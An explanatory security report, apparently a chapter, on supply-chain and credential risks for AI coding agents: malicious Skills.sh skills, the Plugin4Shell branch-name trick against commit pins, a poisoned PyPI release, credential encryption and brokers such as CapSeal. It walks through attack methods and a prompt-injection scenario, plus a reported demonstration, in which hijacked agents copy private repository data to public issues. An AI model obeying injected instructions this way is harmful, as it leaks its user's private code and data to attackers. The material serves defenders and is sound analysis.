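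The main SKILL.md files still described ordinary tasks, and instructed the agent to open the setup file only if Paperclip was not yet installed or running. Skills are normally organised this way to save space in the model's context, but someone who read only the main file would not see the command. Some of the skills didn't contain the command and only referred the agent to another skill that did.

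Skills.sh removed the listings on 2 August, within 12 hours of a report from Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security for AI agents. By then the marketplace's own counters showed more than 1.7 million installs across the family. That total is a poor guide to the number of victims, because it adds up several skills, counts repeated installs by the same user, and includes the days when the files were clean.

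The malicious skills stayed up for 22 days, but outside analysts caught the same attacker much faster on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. They reported a package with a similar stealer, uploaded on 13 July, in under two hours, and found a second one, uploaded on 20 July, within an hour.

It is hard to say how much of this difference comes from PyPI's longer experience with malware, but analysts do inspect new PyPI releases as they appear. Skills.sh would have had a similar chance to catch the change on 11 July if it had rescanned each update. The only thing to notice was a new file with instructions for agents to run a program from an unknown server. A hash check would also have worked if Skills.sh had pinned each skill to the commit it scanned, because its installer would have refused the new files, or kept delivering the old ones, until somebody reviewed the change.

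The pin would have needed to cover more than the skill folders. On 6 July, five days before the skills changed, the attacker put malicious code into the Paperclip server program in the same repository. The skills later instructed agents to install that program. Someone who had checked only the skill folder would have had a valid hash for instructions to install malware.

### Pins that four coding agents did not verify

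Marketplaces for coding agents often pin their plugins to a reviewed commit. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, showed that Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI did not confirm that they had received the reviewed commit.

The attack works because Git lets people give branches almost any name. Someone who controls a plugin's repository creates a branch named with the 40 characters of the pinned hash, puts malicious code on it and makes it the default branch. The string then matches both a commit and a branch when the agent checks it out, and Git uses the branch. The agent installs the malicious code and reports that it successfully installed the pinned version (Constantin, 2026, *Plugin4Shell*). Gemini CLI had a slightly different weakness. It fetched the right commit and then checked out FETCH_HEAD, Git's name for whatever it fetched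 last, so the attacker only had to name the default branch FETCH_HEAD.

The agents used the hash as a name and never computed or compared anything, so nobody had to break the hash function. The repair is to add the fifth step of the list above, which is to use Git to check which commit is in the folder after the checkout, and stop if it isn't the pinned one. Constantin describes this as a one-line fix.

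The victim didn't need to do anything if the plugin was already installed. According to *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026), Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so the agent could replace a harmless plugin with a malicious one by itself. The attacker needed control of the repository, but this isn't hard to get. A plugin's own author might turn malicious, or an attacker might steal a maintainer's account. AIR also reports 925 skills whose repositories were open to takeover or had changed hands in this way, affecting 134,000 agents.

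AIR says these skills were already in use, and whoever took over the repository also gained control of the skill. Both figures come from the firm itself.

AIR also says that the flaw left millions of agents vulnerable. This is an estimate of how many agents could have been attacked, not how many were, and it again comes from a company that sells a rival marketplace. According to the same report, GitHub rejects branch names that look like commit hashes, so plugins hosted there were apparently safe from the first version of the trick. A marketplace could protect most of its users by accepting only plugins hosted on GitHub, but this would exclude other hosts that the agents officially support, and it would not help users of Gemini CLI.

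AIR told the four companies about the flaw in June. Anthropic fixed it in Claude Code 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), which compared AIR's account with the companies' public pages on 27 September, found no sign of a fix for Copilot. Google is retiring Gemini CLI for most users and does not plan to fix it.

### A poisoned release under a genuine name

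In the last case, somebody published two malicious versions of Microsoft's agent-framework, a package which developers install from PyPI to build AI agents. The versions appeared on 17 November 2026 under the package's real name rather than a look-alike, and involved no trick with Git. According to Benjamin Read (2026) in *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*, a report by the security company Wiz, version 1.26.1 appeared at 20:35 UTC and version 1.26.2 at 21:08, and both were gone by 21:30.

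The malicious versions put a small file in a folder that Python reads whenever it starts, so the stealer ran with every Python program in that environment, even one that never used agent-framework. It looked for credentials for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and for GitHub Actions and other build systems, according to Socket's *Microsoft’s agent-framework PyPI package Compromised with Credential Stealer* (2026).

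The package gets about 41,000 downloads a week, or roughly 220 in an average 55 minutes. This is only a rough guide to the number of infections, because some of those downloads would have been of older versions, and one download by a build system can expose a whole team's credentials.

Pinning version 1.26.0 by its hash would have protected a developer. Comparing hashes would not have protected someone who asked for the newest version if the expected hash came from PyPI, because PyPI computes that hash from whatever the publisher uploads, so the malicious file would have matched it. For new versions, waiting was the better remedy, since an installer that ignored any release less than a day old would have skipped these two.

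Signatures might have helped, depending on how the attacker got in. Microsoft had not explained this by 22 November, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked*. Signatures could have stopped an attack in May on another Microsoft package, durabletask. SafeDep's *Malicious durabletask on PyPI* reports that the attacker used a stolen PyPI token to upload three versions directly. No matching commits existed on GitHub, and the project's publishing workflow had not run that day. Some registries support build provenance, a signed record of the source code and automated workflow that produced a package. An installer that required this record would have rejected the three uploads.

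Provenance is weaker against an attacker who controls the workflow. The Paperclip attacker published harmless source code on GitHub with a workflow that did not use it. The workflow instead fetched a package the attacker had uploaded by hand and sent that package to PyPI. A provenance record of the workflow would have been genuine, and only someone who read the workflow would have seen that the package was not built from the published source.

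### What each remedy costs

No single remedy would have worked in all four cases.

| Case | Bundling all content | Checking the hash at install | Rescanning each update | Delaying updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR's skill | Yes | No, the package never changed | Only if the scanner also revisited the link | No |
| Paperclip copies | Partly, by forcing the stealer into the package, where a scanner could see it | Yes, with a pin to the commit that was scanned | Probably | Only with a delay of more than three weeks |
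| Plugin4Shell | No | Yes | No, the pinned commit stayed clean | No, the pinned version stayed the same |
| agent-framework | No | Yes, for users pinned to an earlier version | Probably, if the scan came before the download | Yes, about an hour was enough |

Bundling makes packages larger and lets them go out of date. If a company changes how its software kit works, every skill with a copy of the old instructions needs a new release and another review. Some content, such as today's weather, can't be bundled at all, so most of the 17.7% would probably have to keep fetching things. Marketplace rules can also prevent bundling. ClawHub does not accept compiled programs, so a skill that needs one has to include instructions for the agent to get it elsewhere. The skill could at least include the program's hash, so that the agent could reject a substitute.

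A computer can check a typical skill's hash in a fraction of a second. Most of the work is in reviewing and pinning each new version, and until someone does it, users stay on the old version with all its bugs. Overworked reviewers may start approving new hashes without looking at the changes, and then the pins protect very little.

Rescanning takes computing time and produces more false alarms. If a scanner wrongly flags 5% of harmless versions, and each version is an independent test, a harmless skill with 20 updates has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. In practice the chance is lower, since near-copies tend to get the same verdict. A marketplace could save effort by examining only what has changed since the last approved version. This would have suited the Paperclip case, where the change was one new file, but an attacker could spread a change over several updates that each look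 harmless.

A delay protects users only if someone finds the malware while they wait. Finding it took an hour or two on PyPI and three weeks on Skills.sh. Even if everybody adopts a delay, it still works as long as analysts keep up with scanning every new release, because they don't need a victim to alert them.

The main drawback of delaying updates is that repairs arrive late too. Letting security fixes through at once requires knowing which updates are security fixes, but an attacker can call a malicious release an urgent fix, and honest publishers don't always label real ones. The release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 list nine changes, and according to Digital Matters, none of them mentions the Plugin4Shell repair. A user who delayed everything except announced security fixes would have kept the vulnerable version for the full waiting period.

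## What encrypting stored credentials protects against

On many machines, a malicious skill that gets past the marketplace and the installer can obtain a usable credential just by opening a file. Ordinary malware can open the same file without involving the agent. Encryption prevents some of these thefts, and which ones depends mostly on where the agent keeps the decryption key.

### Credentials in plain files

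OpenClaw can leave readable credentials in openclaw.json, auth-profiles.json, .env and the models.json files that it generates for each agent. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, rates OpenClaw's unencrypted credential files as a critical threat. Users can replace many of these credentials with references called SecretRefs, which OpenClaw uses to fetch the secrets at startup and keep them in memory. A SecretRef can point to a password manager or to another plaintext file, where the secret remains readable. According to OpenClaw, backups and copied configuration files may still contain the old secrets after the switch.

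On a Mac, according to Anthropic, Claude Code stores credentials in Apple's encrypted Keychain. On Linux it stores them in a plain JSON file. SecretSpec's *Claude Code Stores OAuth Tokens in Plaintext* describes an inspection of version 2.1.257 that also found access tokens for remote MCP servers in this file. Only the file's owner has permission to read it, which keeps out the machine's other users. Malware usually runs under the owner's account, so it can usually read the file too.

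Infostealers, programs that search a machine for valuable data and send it to a criminal, already collect such files. In February 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported a case found by Hudson Rock, which tracks these infections. The malware took a victim's openclaw.json, which contained the token for connecting to the agent, and device.json, which contained the private key the victim's device used to sign messages. It also took the agent's memory files, which probably included daily logs of the victim's activities. Hudson Rock's technology chief, Alon Gal, thought the malware was a variant of Vidar, an infostealer known since 2018. It had no special module for OpenClaw and found the files through a general search for certain extensions and folder names.

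Specialised modules followed within months. Expert Insights' *Kynx Infostealer Ships With Dedicated Module for Stealing Data* (2026) describes one called DevGrabber, which collects data from eight AI and coding tools. In October, Symantec reported that new versions of the Aoki stealer took tokens and credential files for Claude, Codex, Cursor, Gemini and several other assistants. Coker's *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (2026) reports that earlier versions had ignored AI tools. A thief can resell a stolen AI key or run up usage on the victim's account.

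It is unclear how many agent credentials criminals have stolen. Rubín's *Infostealers Have Found a New Target* reports a 30-day total of more than 5,000 samples of CallbackBeaver, a stealer that targets Cursor and Claude, but that figure counts copies of the malware rather than victims. According to IntelFusions' *AWS keys top the secrets infostealers steal, Wiz finds* (2026), keys for AI platforms made up only about 5% of the secrets that the security company Wiz analysed from infected machines, against 46% for Amazon Web Services (AWS) credentials. But the 5% understates what an agent's owner can lose, because many agents also hold cloud and GitHub credentials.

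### How the encryption works

Craft Agents, a desktop app for running agents, encrypts its credential file with a widely used method called AES-256-GCM. A program that uses this method takes five steps:

1. It obtains a 256-bit key, which has to stay secret.
2. It picks a nonce, a 96-bit value that it must never use twice with the same key.
3. It uses AES to turn the key, the nonce and a counter into a long stream of bits that looks random to anyone without the key. Wherever the stream has a 1, it flips the corresponding bit of the credentials. The result is the ciphertext.
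4. It computes a 128-bit authentication tag from the key, the nonce and the ciphertext.
5. It saves the nonce, the tag and the ciphertext together.

To decrypt the file, the program recomputes the tag and stops if it doesn't match, since somebody may have altered the file. If the tag matches, the program generates the same stream and flips the same bits back.

A program must use a new nonce each time it encrypts with the same key, though the nonce doesn't have to be secret. If it encrypts two credentials with the same key and nonce, it uses the same stream for both. An attacker who knows one credential can then combine the two ciphertexts to cancel out the stream and work out the other. Programs usually pick nonces at random. The chance of a repeat is about 39% after 2^48 encryptions, although AgentLair's *Vault Security Model*, which describes an online credential store for agents, treats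 it as negligible. The US standards body NIST sets a limit of 2^32 encryptions per key with random nonces. A vault that saved once a second would take 136 years to reach that limit.

A thief who copies only the encrypted file gets the nonce, the tag and the ciphertext, and would have to search 2^256 possible keys to decrypt the credentials. The thief does learn roughly how long the credentials are and anything the program left unencrypted. For example, abmind's *Security*, the documentation of a memory store for agents, describes keeping a readable label such as "OpenRouter API key" beside each encrypted secret so that the agent can search for it.

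### Where the key is

The simplest arrangement is to keep the key in a file next to the vault. ZeroClaw, another agent that people run on their own machines, encrypts the secrets in its configuration file, config.toml, and stores the key in the same folder as .secret_key. Someone who accidentally publishes config.toml on GitHub reveals nothing useful, but malware that copies the whole folder gets both files. ZeroClaw's *Secret Management* (2026) lists this among the system's limits, since any process running as the user can read the key. According to Zeph's *Security*, that agent also stores its vault and private key in one folder by default.

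Craft Agents computes the encryption key from an identifier of the machine, so a copy of the credential file alone won't open on another computer. But the identifier isn't secret. On a Mac or Windows machine, a program can look it up with one command, and on Linux it is in a text file that a thief can copy along with the credential file. Craft Agents hashes the identifier 100,000 times to slow down guessing, but an attacker who can read the identifier doesn't need to guess it.

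A passphrase can keep the key off the disk. Moltis' *Encryption at Rest (Vault)* describes an agent server that encrypts its data with a random key, and encrypts that key with another one computed from the user's password. After a restart, the agent can't use its encrypted secrets until the user logs in, which may be hours later if the restart happens at night. A thief with a copy of the database can try passwords on their own hardware. Moltis slows this down with Argon2id, a function that needs a lot of memory for each guess. But if a guess took a tenth of a second, a thief could still try a million common passwords in about 28 hours.

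So far Moltis encrypts only environment variables. It keeps other model keys and login tokens in separate files and plans to encrypt those later.

People who run servers usually want them to restart unattended, so they store the passphrase where the program can find it. Bernstein, a program that coordinates coding agents, has a file-based vault that takes its passphrase from an environment variable. Anyone who can read both the variable and the vault file can decrypt everything, according to Bernstein's *Secrets and credentials*, so this setup is little better than a key file.

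By default, Bernstein stores credentials in the operating system's keychain (Keychain on a Mac, Credential Manager on Windows, or Secret Service on Linux). The keychain encrypts the credentials and normally unlocks when the user logs in, so there is no key in the agent's folder. But it is also unlocked for anyone who controls the user's session. Servers without a desktop session often have no keychain, so Bernstein also offers the file-based vault.

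A trusted execution environment (TEE) is hardware that runs a program in memory that the rest of the machine, including the operating system, can't read. In remote attestation, the hardware signs a hash of the program it has loaded. A server elsewhere can check the hash and release the decryption key only to the expected program. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) proposes running an agent system's key management in a TEE to protect it if an attacker takes over the host. This would extend the first version of the design, which assumes that the attacker has no administrator access.

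A trusted execution environment (TEE) can protect the decryption key even from an administrator. But if a program inside the TEE decrypts an API key and hands it to an agent outside, the API key is in ordinary memory again.

### What each attacker can get

Whether encryption protects stored credentials from three kinds of attacker depends on where the key is kept. In the table, the laptop's disk has no encryption of its own.

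| Where the key is | Thief with a powered-off laptop | Malware that copies files | Malware running as the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| File beside the vault | No protection | Protects only if the malware misses the key file | No protection |
| Computed from a machine identifier | No protection | Protects unless the malware also takes the identifier | No protection |
| Passphrase that the user types | Protects if it is hard to guess | Protects if it is hard to guess | Protects until the user unlocks the vault |
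| Operating system's keychain | Protects if the login password is hard to guess | Protects unless the malware gets the login password | Little protection after login |
| TEE | Protects if the TEE also requires a login or remote approval | Protects | Protects the key, but not credentials that leave the TEE |

Full-disk encryption such as Apple's FileVault protects more on a stolen laptop than a credential vault does, because it also covers the key file, the chat transcripts and the browser's data. A vault adds little protection against theft if the disk is already encrypted.

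Encryption helps most against malware that only copies files. If the tokens in Hudson Rock's case had been in a vault whose key was kept outside the copied folder, the malware would have got them only in encrypted form, although it would still have got the readable memory files. This protection can be lost if even one plaintext copy of a token exists. Craft Agents says it never stores credentials in plaintext, but the code in its documentation reads tokens from a file called .credential-cache.json without decrypting them. Malware can also trick the user into entering the password that unlocks the keychain, as the ClawHavoc stealer did with a fake dialogue box.

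Malware that keeps running under the user's account can read a key file, record a passphrase as the user types it, or wait until the vault is open. On a Mac, the Keychain may ask for permission before it gives an item to an unfamiliar program, but people are used to approving such requests.

Encryption doesn't protect a credential from a malicious skill that gets the agent to decrypt it, because the skill doesn't need the key. With abmind, the agent can find a secret by its label and call a tool named secret_get, which decrypts the value. The skill's setup instructions only have to tell the agent to make that call and send the result to a "registration" address.

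An access rule can help somewhat. Zeph requires each skill to list the secrets it needs, and passes only those to the commands the active skill runs. A weather skill that didn't list the GitHub token wouldn't receive it, but a malicious skill posing as a GitHub tool could list the token and get it if the user had stored one. Netclaw's *Secrets Management* describes another rule that blocks that agent from opening its own secrets file and key folder.

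Someone who reads logs or conversation history doesn't need the vault either, because users paste keys into chats and scripts print them in error messages. Encrypting the original doesn't protect these copies, so developers try to remove them. Zeph replaces text that starts with a known prefix, such as "ghp_" for GitHub tokens, in the model's replies and in old messages that it puts back into a prompt. It would miss a database password with no standard prefix. The original messages may also remain in the stored history, since Zeph cleans them only when it builds the next prompt.

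Craft Agents filters environment variables to keep secrets out of prompts and logs, but the filter blocks a variable named exactly TOKEN and lets GITHUB_TOKEN through. It also doesn't apply to shell commands, so an agent that printed its environment while fixing an error could put every key in the transcript.

A developer can encrypt the history too. SHADI's *Architecture*, the design of a secure runtime for agents, includes an encrypted database for agent memory and stores its key in the operating system's keychain. This would stop someone who copied the database file from reading it, but an agent that can read its own history can still repeat a secret from it.

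### Why the agent's own access matters more

Jin and colleagues argue that encryption at rest is not enough for agents because a secret is most vulnerable while the agent is using it. To send an email or push code, the agent needs the credential in a usable form. Anyone who steers the agent through a skill or a prompt injection can then use that credential without seeing the decryption key. Keeping an agent always on makes this worse. OpenClaw, for example, loads its secrets at startup and keeps them in memory, so they are available for as long as it runs.

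Auth0, a company that sells login and authorisation services, goes further and says the problem is what skills are permitted to do, not how credentials are stored. In its account, every OpenClaw skill can read the same set of credentials, and the user cannot let a skill search email without also letting it send messages. Encrypting the file would not change those permissions. Auth0 sells the kind of delegation it recommends, but its point is correct for any secret that the agent decrypts and shares with all its skills.

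Still, many real thefts are cruder than this. The rankaj weather skill read the .env file directly and posted what it found. If that file had been encrypted with a key stored elsewhere, the script would have sent useless ciphertext, and its author would have had to rewrite it to get the secret from the agent or its environment.

Infostealers are also crude, because their operators apply the same collection rules to many machines. Three rented programs, Lumma C2, RedLine and Vidar, accounted for 85.7% of the incidents in Wiz's data. Encryption means extra work for their developers with each agent they target, but sometimes only a little. Rubín notes that many stealers get their collection rules from a remote server, so an operator can add a folder without rebuilding the malware. To get ZeroClaw's secrets, the operator would need to collect one folder and run a standard decryption routine.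 To open vaults protected by strong passphrases, the operator would need every victim's passphrase. The case for encryption as a barrier to bulk theft is therefore convincing only when the key is stored away from the encrypted secrets.

A vault also makes it easier to rotate credentials, which means replacing them so that stolen copies stop working. Bernstein can list its stored credentials, test whether they still work and remove them. Removing a Slack token also cancels it with Slack, but removing a personal GitHub token deletes only the local copy. Bernstein directs the user to GitHub's website, and a thief can keep using the token until the user cancels it there. Changing the vault's password does even less about a past theft. In Moltis, a password change doesn't replace the key that encrypts the data, so a thief who already has that key can also read later copies of the database.

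Short-lived credentials limit the damage from a theft even if no one notices it. Bernstein can request a temporary AWS login for a single agent, or a database password that it cancels when the agent exits. A thief who copied one of these would have to use it before it expired or Bernstein cancelled it.

The last benefit is an audit log. Bernstein records each time someone adds, reads, tests or removes a credential in the vault, along with a short fingerprint that identifies the credential without revealing it. After a theft, the owner can see which credentials the agent had used and replace those first. But malware that copies the vault and its key can decrypt the file on another machine without leaving an entry in the log. If a malicious skill gets the agent to fetch a secret, the log does record it, but the entry looks the same as one for a legitimate request.

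## Letting an agent use a credential it cannot read

GitHub needs a valid token to serve an agent's request, but the agent doesn't have to supply it. A broker is a trusted component that attaches the credential to the agent's request, so the agent never holds it. A vault, by contrast, stores credentials and gives them to programs that have permission to ask. With abmind's secret_get tool, for example, a malicious skill could get the agent to fetch a key and would then have it. With a broker, the skill could only get the agent to send a request that uses the key.

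Several brokers have "vault" in their names and include their own store, which blurs the distinction between broker and store. The store can also be separate. *Never Give an AI Agent a Credential* (Bhinder, 2026) describes how the company TRM Labs keeps its secrets in HashiCorp Vault, a widely used store, and has a broker read them from there.

### One request through a broker

Suppose an agent needs the list of open issues in a GitHub project. A strict broker handles the request in six steps:

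1. The agent prepares a request to api.github.com with a placeholder where the token should be. In some designs it instead names a connector, which is a stored record of a service's address and login method.
2. The request goes to the broker, because a setting in the agent's environment names the broker as its proxy.
3. The broker decrypts the request. To do this it presents its own certificate for api.github.com, which an administrator has told the agent's machine to trust. An ordinary proxy passes encrypted traffic along unread and so couldn't add a token.
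4. The broker checks the method (GET to read, POST to create), the host and the path against its rules.
5. It removes any credential that the agent attached, adds the real one, and sends the request to GitHub over a new encrypted connection.
6. It removes any copy of the credential from the reply and passes the rest to the agent.

The last step is necessary because some services repeat a request's headers in their replies. A simple text search would still miss a token that came back in a different encoding.

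Many brokers are less strict. Infisical's *Agent Vault*, the announcement of the open-source broker that TRM Labs uses, describes matching requests by host, with finer filtering planned. Infisical also warns that an agent can switch off the proxy setting, so administrators have to block every other route out of the agent's environment. An agent that got around the broker would have no credential to send, but it would also escape the broker's rules and log.

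Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a broker for agents that run in Docker's sandboxes. The real token stays on the host machine, and the sandbox holds only the placeholder "proxy-managed". The broker attaches a stored GitHub token to requests to six domains, including gist.github.com, where users publish snippets of text.

Docker also has an experimental feature for services that expect the key somewhere other than a header. The broker replaces the placeholder wherever it appears in a request to an approved host. If the host stores text, an agent could save the placeholder in a note there, the broker would replace it with the real key, and the agent could then read the key back. To prevent this, the broker would have to remove the key from replies or replace placeholders only in the field where the service expects a key.

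The real token can still end up in the sandbox. A developer can choose to pass login tokens through unmasked, and if a third-party agent logs in from inside the sandbox, the token is stored there. The protection also depends on encrypted connections. Docker forwards plain HTTP requests without adding a credential, but it doesn't remove one the agent has added.

### CapSeal's narrower permissions

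CapSeal, the prototype that Jin and colleagues published in April 2026, gives the agent permission for one kind of request at a time. The agent opens a session with the broker through a Unix domain socket, a connection between programs on the same machine. The operating system reports which process is at the other end, so another program can't impersonate the agent just by giving the agent's name.

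The agent then requests a permission, specifying the secret it needs and the limits it will accept. In one example, it asks to use a key called OPENAI_API_KEY only for POST requests to api.example.com at the path /v1/chat/completions. A policy engine can grant the request, deny it or require extra approval. If the request is granted, the agent gets a handle, an identifier that works only in that session, until it expires, and for a set number of calls. Someone who stole the handle couldn't use it from another machine.

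Each call must also include a sequence number higher than the last one, an unused nonce, and a current timestamp. These prevent replay, in which an attacker records a valid message and sends it again. A replayed message would have an old sequence number and a used nonce, so the broker would reject it.

Finally, the broker checks the request body against a schema that lists the allowed fields and their types. This stops an agent from using a chat permission to send some other kind of request. It does much less to control what the agent writes, because a field for message text will accept the contents of a private source file as well as an ordinary message.

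For SSH, CapSeal's broker runs the command itself. The example permission fixes the server, the user name and the start of the command, and allows at most three more arguments and 2,048 bytes of output. The broker also checks the server's key against a stored copy, in case someone has redirected the connection.

Docker's approach is looser and lets programs in the sandbox ask the host to sign SSH logins. The programs can't copy the private key, but they can use it on any server that accepts it and that the network rules allow. Jin and colleagues rejected this approach because such a signing service is hard to restrict, but their choice means that existing tools built around signing services have to change.

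### What CapSeal's tests show

Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two baseline systems that gave the agent its secrets directly. Scripted tests covered a legitimate task, an attempt to make the agent reveal a secret, and an attempt to use the secret for an unauthorized purpose, each over HTTP and SSH. The published confidence intervals imply about 100 trials per scenario.

| Outcome | Two baselines | CapSeal |
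|---|---|---|
| HTTP key leaked | 100% | 0% |
| SSH key leaked | 0% | 0% |
| Unauthorised use, HTTP and SSH | 0% | 0% |
| Legitimate task completed, HTTP and SSH | 100% | 100% |

The HTTP result is expected, since an agent can't reveal a key it doesn't have. The tests show no gain for SSH keys or unauthorised use, because the baselines didn't fail there either. The handles and schemas are mostly there to prevent unauthorised use, so to measure their value, the researchers would have needed attacks that succeeded against the baselines.

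The broker added little delay compared with the seconds an agent can spend waiting for its language model. Over 500 trials with a local server, the median HTTP request took 0.309 milliseconds with CapSeal and 0.160 without it, a difference of 0.149. The difference for SSH was 0.208 milliseconds.

### The Corvic experiments

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) describe testing Corvic Security Vault, a commercial broker made by their employer, Corvic AI. On 27 September 2026, they ran code in the product's own sandbox, as an agent would, and looked for ways to find a credential or get the broker to send it to the wrong place.

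In one experiment with a GitHub connector, code requested the current user's details without supplying a token, and GitHub returned them, so the broker must have added one. The researchers then sent requests to services that repeat back whatever they receive, and no token appeared in the replies. A request to OpenAI failed for lack of a key, which suggests that the broker hadn't attached the GitHub token there. A search of the environment variables found nothing that looked like a credential.

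The other experiment used a connector for FRED, an economic database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Searches of the environment variables and 12 common credential locations again found no credential, but the connector didn't work. FRED expects its key in the web address, but the broker was configured to send it in a header. The researchers scored this separately as a functional failure and counted all 16 security probes as passed.

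Sixteen probes are enough to show that the basic mechanism works, at least for GitHub. The study did not cover redirects, login token renewal, or an approved service that an attacker has taken over. Testing redirects would have been useful because a poorly written broker might follow one and send the token to a new address.

Kenney and colleagues also rated eight threats before and after adding a broker. They scored each threat's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two scores.

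| Threat | Without broker | With broker |
|---|---|---|
| User pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Theft of a credential by sending it to another site | 20 | 4 |
| Discovery of a credential in the agent's environment | 20 | 4 |
| Connector with too many privileges | 20 | 15 |
| Reuse of a stolen long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or error messages | 16 | 8 |
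| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |

These numbers are expert judgements, so a fall from 25 to 12 doesn't mean that an attack becomes half as likely. The ranking is still informative, particularly because it comes from people with a reason to praise the product. They expect a broker to help a great deal against credential theft, but much less if the attacker controls an agent whose connector has broad privileges.

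### A sidecar in healthcare

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a broker design for nine OpenClaw agents at a healthcare technology company. An audit in March 2026 had found 12 API keys in one agent's shell start-up file, including a GitHub token and keys for the cloud service that ran its language model. Any program on that machine could read them.

The design puts each agent in a container and runs a second container, called a sidecar, beside it. The containers can communicate over a local network address but have separate files, and only the sidecar has the credentials. To call its language model, the agent sends a request to port 8443 on its own machine. The sidecar adds the key, forwards the request to Anthropic and returns the response. It also limits how often the agent can call, how much it can send and which services it can reach.

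It isn't clear that the company was using the sidecar when the paper appeared. Maiti's abstract presents the whole architecture as deployed, but a table of the fleet's progress lists the sidecar under a system the company was still migrating to. The most recent machines in that table kept credentials in .env files that only their owner could read. The paper's results from 90 days of operation are therefore evidence about audits and file permissions, not about how well the sidecar resists attack.

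Other companies have adopted the same idea. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service in which a proxy fetches login tokens from a vault, so the tokens never enter the sandbox where the model's code runs. In an earlier version, the code and the credentials shared a container, so an attacker could obtain the credentials just by getting the model to read its own environment. But the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* found in March 2026 that most agent systems still handled secrets in an ad hoc way.

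### The confused deputy

A broker checks whether the agent may make a request, but it can't determine who prompted the agent to make it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates this old computer security problem with a "nearly true story" about a compiler, a program that translates code, at the computer company Tymshare. A user could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in its own directory, so the operators had given it permission to write files there.

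A compiler had permission to write to the directory that held the company's billing records. A user who had no right to change those records named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the records. The compiler was a deputy with authority from both the user and the operators, and it had no way to indicate whose authority it was using.

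Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The user would have had to pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and couldn't have passed one for the billing records without already holding such a capability. CapSeal's handles come from this tradition.

Capabilities work less well for a language model than for a conventional program. Hardy's compiler was always meant to use its own permission for statistics and the user's for debugging output, so it only needed a way to keep the two apart. A model decides at each step which permission to use and for what, and injected text can change that decision. If an agent has one handle for reading private files and another for publishing, an attacker can get it to read the files and then publish them.

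### Copying private code without the token

Suppose Alice maintains a public project on GitHub and has a private repository. Her broker holds a GitHub token that covers everything her account can do. It attaches the token to any request to api.github.com, and the agent can't read it. An attacker, Mallory, opens an issue in the public project with hidden instructions for agents.

1. Alice asks her agent to summarise the open issues. The broker attaches the token, and GitHub returns the issues, including Mallory's.
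2. The agent obeys the hidden instructions and requests a source file from Alice's private repository. GitHub returns the file because the token is Alice's.
3. The agent sends GitHub a request to open a new issue in Mallory's public repository, with the source code as its text. GitHub normally lets any user open an issue in a public repository, so it accepts.
4. Mallory reads the code.

Every request went to the approved address with a valid token. The replies contained only source code, so the broker had no secrets to remove. The attack succeeded without Mallory ever getting the token.

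Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated a very similar attack, using a malicious issue to hijack an agent that ran on Claude 4 Opus. The agent published details from the user's private repositories, including a salary and a plan to move to South America, in a pull request to the user's own public project. The demonstration didn't involve a broker, but one that checked only the host would not have stopped the attack. Microsoft (2026) observed attackers trying the same delivery method, placing prompt injections in public repositories with AI workflows, including one hidden in an HTML comment.

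GitHub (2025) later began scanning for secrets, such as access tokens, in what agents send to and receive from public repositories through its MCP server. The scan could catch an agent that tried to post one of Alice's secrets, but it wouldn't catch ordinary source code.

### Narrower and shorter-lived tokens

Alice could have prevented the theft with a token that covered only the public project. The agent didn't need her private code to summarise public issues, and GitHub would have refused the second request. A token's scope is the set of resources and actions it permits, and the service enforces it whatever the agent does.

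But some tasks need broad access. An agent that updates a private app and the public library it depends on has to read one repository and write to the other, which is all Mallory's attack requires. Many services also offer only coarse scopes, such as permission to write email to any recipient. Anthropic also argues against relying on narrow scopes alone, because as models improve, it becomes less safe to assume that they can't do much harm with a limited token.

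Short-lived tokens give a thief less time to use them, but they wouldn't have helped Alice, whose agent could copy the file in seconds with a token that was still valid. A broker makes token theft less likely, so a short lifetime mainly helps if the broker itself leaks the token.

A service can also tie a token to a cryptographic key. Each request then needs a new signature that covers details such as its method, address and time, so someone who steals the token without the key can't use it (*AI Identity*, 2026). In *Agent Authenticator*, Ganesan (2026) proposes keeping such keys in secure hardware. Where the service supports it, his design would replace the ordinary tokens that brokers still hold, which work for anyone who gets a copy. But the hardware would also sign a hijacked agent's request if it was within the agent's permissions. Ganesan therefore classes the Invariant attack as "contained"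 by his design, but expects the design to block some attacks that depend on stolen tokens.

### Rules for each action

A broker or the agent's own software can check the details of each action before it happens. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines the public code of three popular toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which handles payments. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has. By default, none checks whether the values in a call are permitted, so an agent allowed to issue refunds can choose the amount and the recipient.

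Mellafe Zuvic built a checker called ScopeGate to fill this gap. It allows a call only if the tool is on an approved list, restricted values such as account numbers are on their own lists, any payment is below a limit, and the call has a key to prevent accidental repeats where one is required. In one test, a hijacked agent tried to change a merchant's payout account to the attacker's. LangChain made the change, while ScopeGate blocked it because the new account wasn't on the list of approved accounts.

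None of 48 prepared attempts to evade the rules got past the final version of ScopeGate. An earlier version had accepted a payment amount of NaN ("not a number"). A greater-than comparison with NaN is always false, so the check for amounts above the limit did not reject the payment. In another test, a language model tried to get past ScopeGate over 40 rounds and was told the reason for each refusal. All 29 of its unauthorised attempts failed. These results come from ScopeGate's developer and cover a limited set of attacks, but they suggest that simple rules can be hard to evade.

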